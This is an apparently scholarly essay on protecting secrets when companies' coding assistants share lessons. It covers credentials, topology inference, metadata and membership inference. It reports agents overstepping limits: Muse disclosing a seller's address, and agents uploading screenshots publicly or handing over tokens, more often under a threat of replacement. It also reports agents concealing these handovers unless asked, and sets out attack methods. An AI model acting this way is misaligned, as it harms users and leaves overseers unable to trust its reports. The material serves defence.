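In the other case, a Toronto technology reviewer named Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. In a post quoted in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*, Robb wrote that Muse "told people my address and agreed a lowball price" and did not tell him until late that night. By then the buyer had come and gone. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots: the buyer arrived at about 9.15 pm, received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9.27 although Robb was not available, and left at 9.38.

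| Part of the flow | Screenshots | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | A utility company | Robb |
| Kind of information | Billing records | A home address |
| Sender | The manufacturer's coding agent | Muse, acting for the seller |
| Recipient | Anyone on the internet | A buyer |
| Condition one would expect | Use for billing and for maintaining the billing software | The seller has agreed to the sale and the pickup |

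The screenshots went to the wrong recipient. It was probably acceptable for the reviewers to see them, but no business norm allows a company to publish another company's bills. The developer's permission would not have changed this, because the developer had no right to publish the records.

Robb's address went to a buyer, a normal recipient for the address of someone selling from home. But a seller normally agrees to the sale and the time first, and Robb had done neither. The entry must therefore protect his address "from any buyer whose pickup Robb has not confirmed". Hiding it from everyone would make the sale impossible, and allowing it to go to all buyers would permit the disclosure that happened.

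Robb had arguably consented to the disclosure, which he later learned came down to "always allow" permissions he had granted. KSL's version of the Associated Press report adds that the address was in a template for replies to buyers. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, reports Meta's response that Muse usually asks for permission. Robb told the Associated Press he had expected it to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. On the facts available, the flow broke the norm even though the software had permission, so a permission setting is a poor substitute for an entry in the list. The account rests mainly on Robb's screenshots and what he says he learned afterwards, so the exact cause is less certain than the outcome.

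Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knows where he lives. The buyer also had a privacy interest, which got little attention. Robb's address is blacked out in the published screenshot, but several news reports print the buyer's first name.

Glow's wider findings need some caution. It counted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, and TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of organisations at 343. Glow sells security software, and Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) points out that it has not published how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders obtained them. The mechanism is better supported, because Glow reproduced it in its lab with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 5 and working on a copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent's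 written reasoning covered how the reviewers could see the images but not who else could.

Within a week, more than a dozen agents at a software vendor had saved the public-repository workaround as a skill to use on every development task. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. The skill need not have contained any secrets, so a filter that looks for private facts in lessons could have passed it, yet every agent that used it published private facts of its own. The operators therefore also have to check the list against what a lesson will lead its recipients to do.

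Contextual integrity is limited by its dependence on settled norms, which companies have hardly begun to form for assistants that trade lessons. A, B and C would have to write their own, probably in a contract. The theory is also better at judging whether information was shared appropriately than at judging what someone can infer from it. A's lesson went to B under terms both accepted, and the problem arose because the testing firm could combine it with other information. The theory helps to fill in the "from whom" column but leaves open the harder question of what each observer can infer.

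### When interests conflict

Some of the listed interests will conflict. The hospital may reasonably want to know what C's assistant has shared about its systems, with whom, and when. A complete record would provide this information, but it would also show the hospital, without A's or B's agreement, that A is asking about access to sensitive records and that B keeps asking about the quirks of version 3.

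C could give the hospital a copy of every lesson it sent, with the date and the number of recipients but without the recipients' names or questions. The hospital could then see what C sent, although it couldn't judge whether the recipients were trustworthy. An independent auditor with the full record could judge that, but then one more party would know everything in it. Either way, the record is a new store of secrets and needs its own entry in the list, including a date on which C deletes it.

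B's secret conflicts with the interests of its own customers. Hiding the version number makes an attack somewhat less likely while B upgrades, but it also keeps customers from learning that a known security hole puts their data at risk. If the entry lasts "until B upgrades", B can put off the upgrade for years while the exchange protects its secret. A fixed end date would be better for the customers and would still give B time to upgrade.

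Putting a price on each loss and choosing the lowest total, as Savaux and colleagues do for the students, may be a fair way to settle such conflicts among A, B and C, since each of them gains from the exchange and can leave it. It is much less fair to the hospital's patients, whose losses could be outweighed by benefits that go entirely to other people. For third parties, a limit on what may leak seems more defensible than a price. The limit can't be zero, because almost any lesson carries some tiny risk, but the operators can set it with the privacy budget ε, choosing a lower value for the patients' entries than for their own.

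The list for the three companies might then look like this. The observers differ from row to row, even for the same company. For instance, the testing firm must not learn about A's plan, but it has to know B's version to test B's upgrade.

| Holder | Fact to hide | From whom | For how long | Harm if learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It plans to buy a rival | B, C, the memory's host, the testing firm, the rival | Until A announces the purchase | A higher price or a competing bid |
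| A | It knows how the library behaves above 50,000 users (possession) | The testing firm, the rival, anyone else who knows both firms' sizes | Until A announces the purchase | The figure points to the plan |
| A | Which cloud service runs its load tests | B, C, the host | While A uses the service | An attacker knows which supplier to study |
| Employees on A's payrolls | Their salaries | Everyone except their employer and A's payroll staff | Permanently | Embarrassment, fraud |
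| B | It still runs version 3 | A, C, the host | Until the upgrade, or a fixed date if that comes first | An attack through the published hole |
| B | Its system prompt delays the upgrade until January | A, C, the host | Until the upgrade | An attacker knows how long the hole will stay open |
| B's engineer | She caused the outage | A, C, the host, future employers | For the rest of her career | Damage to her reputation |
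| The hospital | It is C's client | A, B, the host | As long as the contract requires, perhaps after it ends | Targeted attacks; C breaks its contract |
| The hospital | Its assistant exchanges messages with C's (topology) | A, B, the host | As long as the contract requires | The connection identifies the client |
| The hospital's staff | Which records each of them opened | Everyone except the hospital and C's authorised engineers | As long as the logs exist, and afterwards in any copy | Unfair suspicion, harassment |
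| The hospital's patients | Anything in their records | Everyone except those who treat them or lawfully maintain the system | Permanently | Exposure of an illness, discrimination |
| A, B and C, each for itself | Passwords and access keys | Everyone who does not need them, including peers | Until the operator replaces them | Access to an entire system |

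## Credentials

Passwords and access keys, in the last row of that list, differ from the other entries because they give their holder the power to act. Learning that A plans to buy a rival gives B information it shouldn't have, but obtaining the password to A's payroll database lets B read every salary there and perhaps change them.

A *credential* is any secret that a system accepts as proof of who is asking or what they may do. Besides passwords, coding assistants often hold access tokens and signing keys. An access token lets a program make requests to the service that issued it. An instance uses a signing key to sign its messages so that others can check who sent them. Anyone with A's key could therefore publish false lessons in A's name.

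A single posted token gives away access to everything it opens, whereas a hint about the takeover only shifts a peer's guess a little. Low leak rates are therefore not very reassuring. If A's assistant included a token in 1 per cent of its lessons, independently each time, the chance of at least one leak in 100 lessons would be 63 per cent.

The limit for credentials should be zero, which is more realistic than for most of the other entries. B can't ask about the upgrade without hinting at its version, but A can leave passwords out of any lesson about the library without making the lesson less useful.

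A can also revoke a credential by telling the service to stop accepting it, whereas A can't make B forget the takeover. But revocation doesn't make data secret again if someone copied it while the credential worked, as when an intruder has already downloaded the salaries. The entry for each credential should therefore also record which system it opens, what its holder may do there, when it expires and who can revoke it.

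### Trading a token for help

An experiment that the American company AE Studio reported in November 2026 shows that agents sometimes give a credential away knowingly. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, said their instructions explicitly described the token as a secret they should not share. The agents could visit a forum of 24 other agents that had the solution, but the forum required newcomers to post the token and run a setup script first.

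| Where the agents sought help | Posted the token | Ran the untrusted script |
|---|---|---|
| The forum that demanded both (181 trials) | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary forums | 2% | 0% |

Pressure made the agents less careful. When the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent without the threat.

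Leak rates varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for many of the leaks. If those 50 trials are among the 181, the other models posted the token about one time in five. TechRadar links the difference to price, but three named models are too few to establish that, and GLM-5.3 is not much cheaper than GPT-6.1-Sol for input. De Lucena also noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. Zero leaks in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. A can still act on this result, because it chooses the model that guards its own token.

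Few agents reported what they had done unless asked. Of 43 agents that handed over the token, eight told their users unprompted, and all 43 acknowledged it when the researchers asked directly. Agents volunteered 15 of 117 script runs and admitted 109 when asked. An operator that relies on its assistant to volunteer this information will miss most handovers. Asking a direct question after every exchange takes almost no effort and would have revealed every handover in this experiment, but it would have missed eight script runs, so the operator should also check the logs.

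These counts don't match the percentages. Fifteen per cent of 181 is about 27 handovers, not 43, and 24 per cent is about 43 script runs, not 117. ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) quotes a post about a further 49 runs, in which agents came across only leftover notes about the forum. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script, which raises the totals only to about 30 handovers and 48 script runs. The larger counts may include other versions of the test, but neither account says so. The percentages are the better guide to how often agents gave in. The counts are useful mainly for showing that agents rarely disclosed what they had done.

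A written rule against sharing credentials seems to help. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one agent presses another for a token that controls software deployment. Without a rule, the target handed over the token in the first round or two. With a rule that stated a consequence, Qwen3-32B refused for a whole episode, even when the other agent claimed to be authorised and asked it to spell the token letter by letter. But while refusing, it named the file that held the token. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a similar weakness, in which an agent withholds the secret but its ordinary troubleshooting replies give the attacker a new excuse to ask for it.

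The forum was artificial, and A, B and C don't demand tokens from each other. AE Studio modelled it on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which one agent posted working credentials to a board that many agents shared, as MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes. The three companies can reduce the temptation by sharing lessons without asking for anything in return, and by forbidding any peer to ask for a credential or to refuse help unless the other runs its code.

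### Credentials inside a lesson

Credentials can also leak by accident, without any bargain. Suppose A's assistant writes a correct and useful lesson on how it fixed the dropped connections. To let others reproduce the fault, it copies the command that started the load test, and the command includes the token for A's testing service. To show the longer timeout, it pastes the whole settings file, which also contains the database password. To show the error, it attaches a log in which the library has printed the full database address, including the username and password.

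Configuration files are risky because they often hold many secrets at once. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* reports a case that the security company NordLayer observed with its monitoring tool. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a file for a single access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for two other systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) and exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the exposed passwords.

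A configuration file can be enough to take over an agent's identity. Krebs on Security (2026) reports security tester Jamieson O'Reilly's warning about badly configured installations of the assistant OpenClaw. Outsiders could read the complete configuration file, including signing keys, through the web interface and use that access for impersonation.

Logging can copy a credential to places that nobody thinks of as storage. Inc. Russia describes how the researcher Kenneth Russell DeGraff traced a group of OpenAI agents that exchanged data through public websites. The agents used the public click statistics of a university's link-shortening service as a notepad. One link's log contained more than 200 requests to an FBI crime database, some of them with what looked like a working access key. DeGraff reported the key to the FBI and the university without testing it. By his account, the agents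 had put the key on a public page by including it in their requests, and nobody had broken in.

Anand found similar leftover data in code that agents contributed to public projects, including usernames, file paths, proxy addresses, digital wallets and the agents' own instructions. Some later contributions gave only a short structured record of the contributor, platform, software version and date. The exchange could similarly give lessons fixed fields for the version, the symptom and the changed setting, with no space for a raw log. That would remove most accidental credentials, though Anand notes that the short record is still a fingerprint.

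Reusable skills need the same care as lessons. *StealthBench* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found that shared skill definitions can leak credentials between separate customers of the same service.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

The first choice is to keep the credential where the assistant can't read it and let a separate component, a *broker*, use it. When A's assistant needs a load test, it sends the broker the test settings. The broker checks that A permits such a test, adds the token, sends the request to the testing service, removes any trace of the token from the reply, and returns the result.

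The assistant can't paste, trade or spell out a token it has never held, so keeping tokens from it prevents both accidental leaks and handovers. De Lucena similarly advises people to assume that outsiders can reach anything the model can reach.

Leaving the token out of the assistant's instructions isn't enough to protect it. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a case on GitHub, which by default withheld secrets from code that outsiders submitted. But most agent integrations relied on a setting that put the secrets into the agent's running environment, where a hidden instruction could make the agent reveal them. The broker also has to run outside the agent's process. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) identifies safeguards inside that process as a distinct cause of failure, because text that subverts the agent can subvert them too.

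A broker protects the secret, but a peer could still persuade A's assistant to request a permitted but harmful action, such as an enormous load test at A's expense. The broker also can't protect credentials that it doesn't hold. In NordLayer's second case, an employee's assistant couldn't reach internal documents through the approved connection, so the employee asked whether creating a new access token would work. The assistant confirmed that it did.

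### Ten minutes instead of ninety days

The next choice is to limit what someone can do with a stolen token. A service can issue tokens that expire quickly, work for only one caller and permit only one task. Current practice falls far short of this. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. The analysis found that 88 per cent need credentials and 53 per cent rely on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5 per cent use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

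To see what a shorter life achieves, write L for the token's lifetime, a for its age when it leaks, r for the delay before somebody reads it, and d for the delay before A revokes it, both counted from the leak. The reader can then use the token for

max(0, min(L − a, d) − r)

Suppose A's assistant posts a lesson that contains a token issued four minutes earlier. The memory's host can read the lesson at once, while B's assistant finds it an hour later.

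| Situation | 90-day token | 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| The host reads it at once; A revokes it after 3 days | 72 hours | 6 minutes |
| B's assistant reads it after an hour; A revokes it after 3 days | 71 hours | 0 |
| B's assistant reads it after an hour; A never notices | Almost 90 days | 0 |

The short lifetime helps most in the last row because it works even if nobody notices the leak. That matters when only eight of 43 agents report a handover unprompted. It helps much less against a reader who is ready to use the credential immediately. Six minutes is 720 times shorter than 72 hours, but it may be enough time for a program to copy a payroll database, and a forum that demands a token receives it while it is still valid.

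Tying the token to its caller protects against the waiting reader. An ordinary token is a *bearer* token, which works for anyone who has it, from anywhere. For a caller-bound token, the service also stores a public key that belongs to A's broker. The broker signs every request with the matching private key, ideally kept in hardware that doesn't allow the key to be exported. The host could copy the token from the lesson, but it couldn't use it even during the six minutes, because it couldn't produce the signature.

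This fails if the attacker's code runs on A's own machine and can ask the broker to sign. Running the forum's script might have allowed that, and more agents ran the script than posted the token. Restricting the token to one purpose limits the damage, because a token for load tests can't open the payroll database, but it doesn't prevent misuse within that purpose.

Short token lifetimes also create a new target for thieves. An assistant that works for eight hours needs 48 ten-minute tokens, and each request requires proof of identity. If that proof is a permanent password in the assistant's settings file, a thief can take it and keep requesting new tokens, so the broker should hold the password instead.

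### Scanning and replacing

Scanning outgoing text catches some of what the first two measures miss, such as an old password left in a settings file. Credentials are easier to scan for than most secrets because many have a recognisable format, so A can search for likely patterns. A also knows its own credentials, so it can compare each lesson with a protected list of them.

Scanners still miss things. RECONS missed nearly a quarter of fixed-format identifiers. A token spelled out letter by letter or split between two messages won't match the list, and neither will a password in a screenshot. A scanner that checks only A's lessons also won't catch a key in a web request, which is how the agents in DeGraff's case exposed theirs. The scanner has to cover every channel on the map that carries text out of A.

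When a credential leaks, A should *rotate* it, which means revoking it and issuing a new one. A should do this even if the host deletes the lesson immediately, because A can't know who copied it. Many owners don't rotate leaked credentials. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in Model Context Protocol configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were still valid. Rotation ends access for everyone who has the old credential, but it depends on somebody noticing the leak and can't undo what was done with the credential before then.

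Revoking a token can also prompt an assistant to look for another way to get access. In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent found that its GitHub token had stopped working after a leak scan. While looking for an alternative, it read a file with credentials for two unrelated services. This didn't count as misuse in the audit, but a measure meant to contain a leak had led the agent to bring more secrets into its context. A should therefore give its assistant the replacement, or access through the broker, at the same time as it revokes the old token.

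When A revokes a leaked signing key, B and C also have to decide what to do with lessons that already carry its signature, since some could be forgeries. If the memory's host records when each entry arrived, B and C can discard the lessons that arrived after the leak and keep the rest. If A doesn't know when the key leaked, it has to check every lesson signed with that key and sign the genuine ones again.

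## Who works with whom: the topology of the system

A's signature on a lesson shows readers that the lesson is genuine, but it also shows that A takes part in the exchange. If C passes on the signed lesson, readers learn that C is in contact with A. The system's topology (which instances exist and which communicate) can therefore leak even if every lesson is harmless.

Suppose A has hired C to add access logging to its payroll records before A takes over the rival's customers. Their assistants now exchange private messages with each other and also trade lessons with B. B must not learn that A and C are working together. A payroll firm that hires an access-logging specialist probably expects to look after more records, so B could guess this about A and combine the guess with A's figure of 50,000 users.

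The topology is sensitive for reasons beyond business relations. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIA* that developers put a lot of work into arranging a team of agents well, so a competitor who learns the arrangement can copy it. An attacker can also use it to find and target only the most important agent, such as one that collects the work of all the others.

### Three separate secrets

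The threat model needs separate entries for the existence of an instance, a link between two instances, and the shape of the whole graph. The hospital's assistant needs its existence kept secret, since B doesn't know about it. B already knows that A and C exist, so they need to hide only their link. A firm that sells a team of agents might list all of them in its brochure and still want to hide how they are connected.

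These secrets also differ in how easy they are to guess. Seven agents have 21 possible links, which allow about two million different graphs. Three companies have three possible links, and B already knows about its own two. B only has to work out whether A and C are linked, so even a weak hint may be enough.

### Inferring links from what agents write

In Wu and colleagues' attack, an outsider sends questions to a team of agents and sees only the final answers. The attacker words the questions so that the answers include the agents' intermediate reasoning. An agent that has read another's work tends to build on it, so the attacker looks for pairs whose reasoning is unusually similar, after discounting similarity that comes from working on the same task or running on the same model.

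The attack averaged an AUC of 0.87 on general questions, mathematics and programming, with a best of 0.99. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen pair with no link, so guessing would score 0.5.

B is in a better position than this outsider because it takes part in the exchange. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker like B, which controls one agent, knows which others take part, and has recordings of conversations from a similar system of its own. The attacker trains a classifier on these recordings to recognise which agent wrote a message from its content and style, without ever asking for an agent's identifier.

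The classifier identified senders with an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the type of task. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true answers found, and 1 is perfect. Identifying senders gives the attacker its own agent's links. To find the rest of the graph, the attacker can induce neighbouring agents to pass on their conversation histories, which gave F1 scores of 0.87 to 1.00, or passively estimate the missing links with a model trained on known graphs, which gave 0.79 to 0.82. Filtering out agent identifiers reduced the success of an earlier attack almost to zero, but WebWeaver continued to work. It also remained effective as the number of agents grew from 5 to 20.

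Three coding assistants would probably be harder to tell apart than the agents in the larger tests. Those agents had very different jobs, such as checking physical plausibility or looking for stereotypes, whereas A, B and C all write about the same library. Xiong and colleagues didn't test any live collaboration. But B doesn't need a second system to collect training data, because it already has a stock of lessons signed by A and C. If C posts a lesson containing a paragraph that A's assistant wrote, B might recognise the style.

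### Showing the attacker a false graph

Two defences from 2026 are designed to mislead such attackers. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, which uses the real graph for the work but shows outsiders evidence of a false one. It picks a false graph that differs enough from the real one but could plausibly do the same job. It then writes text suggesting the false links and paraphrases the agents' real output to remove signs of the true ones.

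Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Illusion* that this works only if the defender can rewrite everything the attacker sees. Real messages might leak through an agent's memory, for example. *Illusion* therefore adds false links to the running system and sends fake messages over them. It chooses messages that barely change the recipient's behaviour, and checks after each addition that the system still gives much the same answers.

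| Defence | What the attacker sees | Result against CIA | Cost | Tested against an attacker who knows of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | Final answers | AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 on systems built with one design method | Extra model calls for false evidence and paraphrases; a small loss of accuracy | Not in the main experiments |
| Illusion | Messages between agents, in order | F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.62 | About 1,000 extra tokens (the word fragments a model processes) for three false links | Yes, with two filters for fake messages |

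The two results shouldn't be ranked against each other because they use different measures. An instruction meant to block such questions left the AUC at 0.72 to 0.81. MIRAGE did better, but some signal remained. For Illusion, the test confirmed that accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the original in 16 of 18 settings. In the other two, both on difficult science questions, measured accuracy fell by about two points, but the test couldn't rule out a larger loss.

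An attacker who knows about MIRAGE might do better than these figures suggest. At the most extreme setting that He, Wen and colleagues tested, the false graph shares no links with the real one. An attacker who knew this setting was in use could rule out every link they saw, which would narrow down the real graph.

Cheung and colleagues let the attacker discard suspicious messages before inferring the graph. Its F1 score fell further, from 0.63 to about 0.5, because the filters also threw away many genuine messages. The score fell even with a filter that was given the exact number of fake messages. But both filters were general-purpose, and an attacker with its own copy of Illusion could train a detector on Illusion's output. Cheung and colleagues leave stronger attackers of this kind to future work.

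Neither defence suits the three companies as it stands. MIRAGE assumes an attacker outside the system, but B is inside it and receives real messages. Illusion accounts for leaked messages, but it builds each fake message partly from the sender's real output. That may be harmless among agents with one owner, but between companies it would give A's information to a recipient that doesn't need it.

### What encryption leaves visible

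A and C could encrypt their private messages so that nobody else can read them. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, assumes such encryption and asks what an observer can still see. The observer sees each message's sender and recipient addresses, time, size and direction. These *metadata* are enough to draw the graph, because each message shows that two addresses are in contact.

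Several observers can collect evidence of which agents work together. A network provider can see the traffic on its own lines, a relay's operator can see what the relay forwards, and the operator of a registry, which agents use to find each other, can see who looked up whom. Dangol gives the example of an agent that looks up a sanctions-screening service and then calls services for payment settlement and contract review. Without reading any of the messages, an observer could guess that somebody is preparing a cross-border deal.

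A few companies already see a large share of such traffic. Dangol collected 1,424 agent addresses from the public registry of the Model Context Protocol and found that one provider, Cloudflare, stood in front of 42 per cent of them. Three providers together covered 75 per cent. Such a provider sees who contacts the agents behind it, but not everything those agents do elsewhere. The registry changes quickly, so these shares are only indicative.

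Metadata can also reveal what the agents are doing. Dangol's classifier identified the type of task in traffic recorded from real agents about six times as often as chance, and could do so from the opening of an exchange. It failed on patterns of work missing from its training data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites further work that identified agents from their encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. It also notes that this is difficult in practice because the observer needs a position on the network path and models trained for each agent and provider.

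A hosting firm that serves both A and C has such a position, but B does not, so A and C's entry in the list of protected interests should name the firm as well as B. B can still draw inferences from the timing of what it receives. If A's assistant starts recommending C's latest correction an hour before C publishes it, B can guess that A and C are in touch.

### Relays, batches, padding and dummy messages

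Tools for hiding metadata existed long before AI agents, and each adds delay or uses extra bandwidth. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose that each company sends ten messages a day, averaging 2 kilobytes and never exceeding 8.

| Measure | What it hides | What remains visible | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | The direct connection between A and C | Both ends, to the relay; matching times, to anyone who watches both sides | Twice the traffic, usually less than a second of delay |
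| Hourly batches at the relay | Which incoming message became which outgoing one | Sizes, and everything if a batch holds one message | 30 minutes of delay on average |
| Padding to 8 kilobytes | The size of each message | Who sends to whom, and when | Four times the traffic |
| Hourly dummy messages between every pair | Which messages are real, and so which pairs cooperate | Who takes part | About 1.2 megabytes a day instead of 60 kilobytes; 30 minutes of delay on average |

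If there is only one relay, whoever runs it can see that A is communicating with C. *Onion routing* avoids this by sending the message through several relays under layers of encryption, so that each relay's operator can see only the stops immediately before and after it. With three relays, a message is sent four times instead of once. Somebody who watches both A and C can still notice that a message reaches C just after A sends one.

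Batching prevents this matching by time. The relay collects messages and releases them together in random order, as in a *mix network*. If a batch held five messages of equal size, an observer would have a one-in-five chance of following any one of them. But the three companies send only 30 messages a day in total, so an hourly batch would often contain one message or none. Waiting for five would delay the first by more than three hours.

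Dummy messages solve the problem of low traffic. Every hour, each assistant sends each of the others one encrypted message of 8 kilobytes, filled with random data if there is nothing to send. An outside observer then sees the same traffic whether A and C cooperate or not. This is about 19 times the original traffic, but it is still tiny for three companies that send short texts. A large exchange would need far more bandwidth. A thousand companies would send 24 million messages a day, or about 190 gigabytes, and would do better to send their dummies to a chain of relays.

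These measures work best together. In Dangol's tests, only the full set of protections, which also covered how agents find each other, brought the classifier close to chance. Training a classifier on the protected traffic didn't undo the effect. This is stronger evidence than a test against an attacker unaware of the defence would give, but the classifier was trying to identify the type of task rather than a single link such as the one between A and C.

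### Replacing names with codenames

None of this helps if a message to B mentions A by name. According to Léauté and Faltings, an agent can learn about a stranger by having to exchange messages with it or by receiving a message whose content identifies it. A rule that only partners may contact each other prevents only the first. Agents can easily cause the second by accident, because forwarded text often includes a signature, a reply address or a remark such as "A's assistant suggested this".

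In their solution, each agent gives its partners random *codenames* to use in place of its real name. Suppose the three companies need to book weeks on a shared test server. B can't share a week with either of the others, while A and C want the same week so that C's engineers can help. To avoid collecting everyone's requirements in one place, the assistants pass them along a chain from C to B to A, each adding its own.

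Without codenames, C would send B a table that shows how well each combination of B's week and A's week suits C. The table would reveal that C's plans depend on A's. With codenames, the procedure goes like this:

1. A picks a random number, say 481907, to stand for its own choice, and random labels to stand for the weeks. It sends these to C over a secure channel, along with a secret random number for each label. B gets a different codename for A.
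2. C fills in its table, writing 481907 instead of A's name and the labels instead of A's weeks. It adds the matching secret number to every entry under each label, so that B can't tell which combinations are acceptable to C.
3. B adds its own requirements, works out its best week for each possible case, and sends the resulting table to A. It has used 481907 throughout without knowing whom it stands for.
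4. A recognises both codenames as its own, subtracts the secret numbers and chooses a week.
5. The decision travels back along the chain under the same codenames, and B and C look up the weeks that go with it.

A gives B a separate codename because B would recognise 481907 if A had sent it the same number. Léauté and Faltings describe a version that uses one codename for all partners, which keeps messages smaller but leaks information in this way. With separate codenames, B doesn't know that its codename and C's both refer to A, so its table covers all nine pairs of weeks instead of three single weeks. Each further codename would triple the table again.

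Codenames alone don't protect A and C here. B sees that C's table depends on an unidentified party, which in a group of three can only be A. The method is meant for agents that don't already know who takes part, so it isn't at fault. With ten companies there would be several candidates, although B might narrow them down over many rounds.

A and C could disguise their link by having every pair of companies declare a requirement, even an empty one that allows any combination. C's table would then always include a codename. The disguise is imperfect because an empty requirement leaves B's weeks in the same order of preference under every label, while a real one may change the order. A simpler option would be for A and C to agree on a week over their private channel, with hourly dummy messages to hide the traffic, and then book separately. B would have to fit around them and could still become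 suspicious if they booked the same week every time.

Lessons are harder to protect than bookings because they are free text. A codename can replace A's name in a lesson, but A's style and other identifying details remain. C should therefore not forward A's signed lesson about dropped connections to B. C could instead test the fix and publish the result in its own words, without mentioning A. But B may then wonder how a small contractor knows how the library behaves above 50,000 users.

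## Whether an instance knows a particular thing

C's rewritten lesson could make B suspicious simply because C has it. The fact that an instance knows something can be secret even when the knowledge is public. Anyone can read about a published security hole, but a company that keeps notes on working around it probably hasn't closed it. A bank's file on a small firm may contain only press cuttings, but someone who learns that the file exists could still guess that a merger is coming. A clinic that has a file on someone has probably treated that person, regardless of what the file contains.

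Questions also reveal information, because an assistant usually asks for knowledge it lacks and needs for its current work. Suppose A examines its rival's software before the purchase and finds that the rival runs version 3 of the library, with the published hole. A's assistant needs a workaround that will last until the rival upgrades, and B has one. A runs version 4, so if it asks B about a hole in version 3, B will wonder whose software A is examining. If B's assistant then supplies a tested workaround, A will conclude that B still runs version 3. Removing names and figures from the workaround would protect neither company.

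### Four ways possession leaks

A correct answer is the most direct evidence that an instance knows something. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that when a language model searches a database before it answers, its answers tend to be more accurate and consistent if the database holds the relevant content. When B's assistant names the exact setting that blocks the hole, it has probably dealt with the hole before.

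B could tell its assistant to refuse such questions, but a refusal also leaks information if it differs from the assistant's answer when it doesn't know. The assistant might say "I don't know" about a flaw it has no knowledge of and "I can't discuss that" about the hole in version 3. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) saw early signs of this in models that were told not to confirm or deny guesses about a code and refused when a request contained part of it.

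The speed of a reply alone can reveal whether an instance already has the answer. Some AI services store their answers and reuse them for similar questions. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested such a store on 40 medical topics. Stored answers arrived about 70 to 450 milliseconds sooner than new ones, depending on the model. By timing the reply, an attacker could tell with 99.2 per cent accuracy whether somebody had already asked about a topic, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the host of the exchange reused answers this way, A could time its own question to learn whether another company had asked about version 3.

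Yan and Zhang's defence delays stored answers until they take as long as new ones, which reduced the attacker's success to between 47 and 54 per cent. But the delays start only after a burst of questions on different topics, because the defence is designed for an attacker who needs many questions to extract a long secret. Whether an instance knows a particular thing is a yes-or-no secret, so a single question may be enough to reveal it, and the delay should apply from the start. The extra wait seems acceptable. When Yan and Zhang delayed every sensitive request in a related system, which reuses partly processed text, the wait for the first word rose from about 150 to 417 milliseconds. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the time gap that leaks information in such systems grows with larger models and longer shared text, and shrinks on faster processors.

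The amount of detail in an answer can have the same effect. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), language models wrote short stories while hiding a word. The word never appeared, but a model hiding "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless outputs carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. An adversary trained to exploit this recovered complete US social security numbers from agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So B's assistant might give suspiciously specific advice about version 3 without ever mentioning its version.

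The last leak comes from comparing two versions of a shared memory. Suppose the host removes the contributors' names, and each company downloads a copy every night. B connects on Tuesday for the first time in a week, and Tuesday's copy has one new lesson, about version 3. Anyone who knows when B connected can guess who wrote it. If B withdraws the lesson on Wednesday, the others still have Tuesday's copy, so they can also see which lesson someone wanted removed. The host can make this harder by publishing changes once a month, although with three contributors there are still few suspects.

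### Testing whether a record is there

*Membership inference* is the attempt to decide whether a given record is in a system's data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it. Earlier work mostly concerned the data used to train a model, but recent attacks on searchable databases and agents' memories are closer to what A could try on B.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built an attack from 30 ordinary-looking questions:

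1. A language model reads the record and writes a short summary, plus 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without the record.
2. Another model answers the questions with the record in front of it.
3. The attacker sends the target each question together with the summary, which helps the target's search find the record if it is there.
4. Each matching answer raises the score and each "I don't know" lowers it. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a hit.

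Even an honest "I don't know" therefore helps the attacker, because it suggests that the record is absent.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, needed only five questions to infer whether a model's database contained a particular record. They asked open questions and checked whether the claims in each answer followed from the record. When they sent the same questions to a model with no database, the attack did no better than chance, so the signal came from the stored documents.

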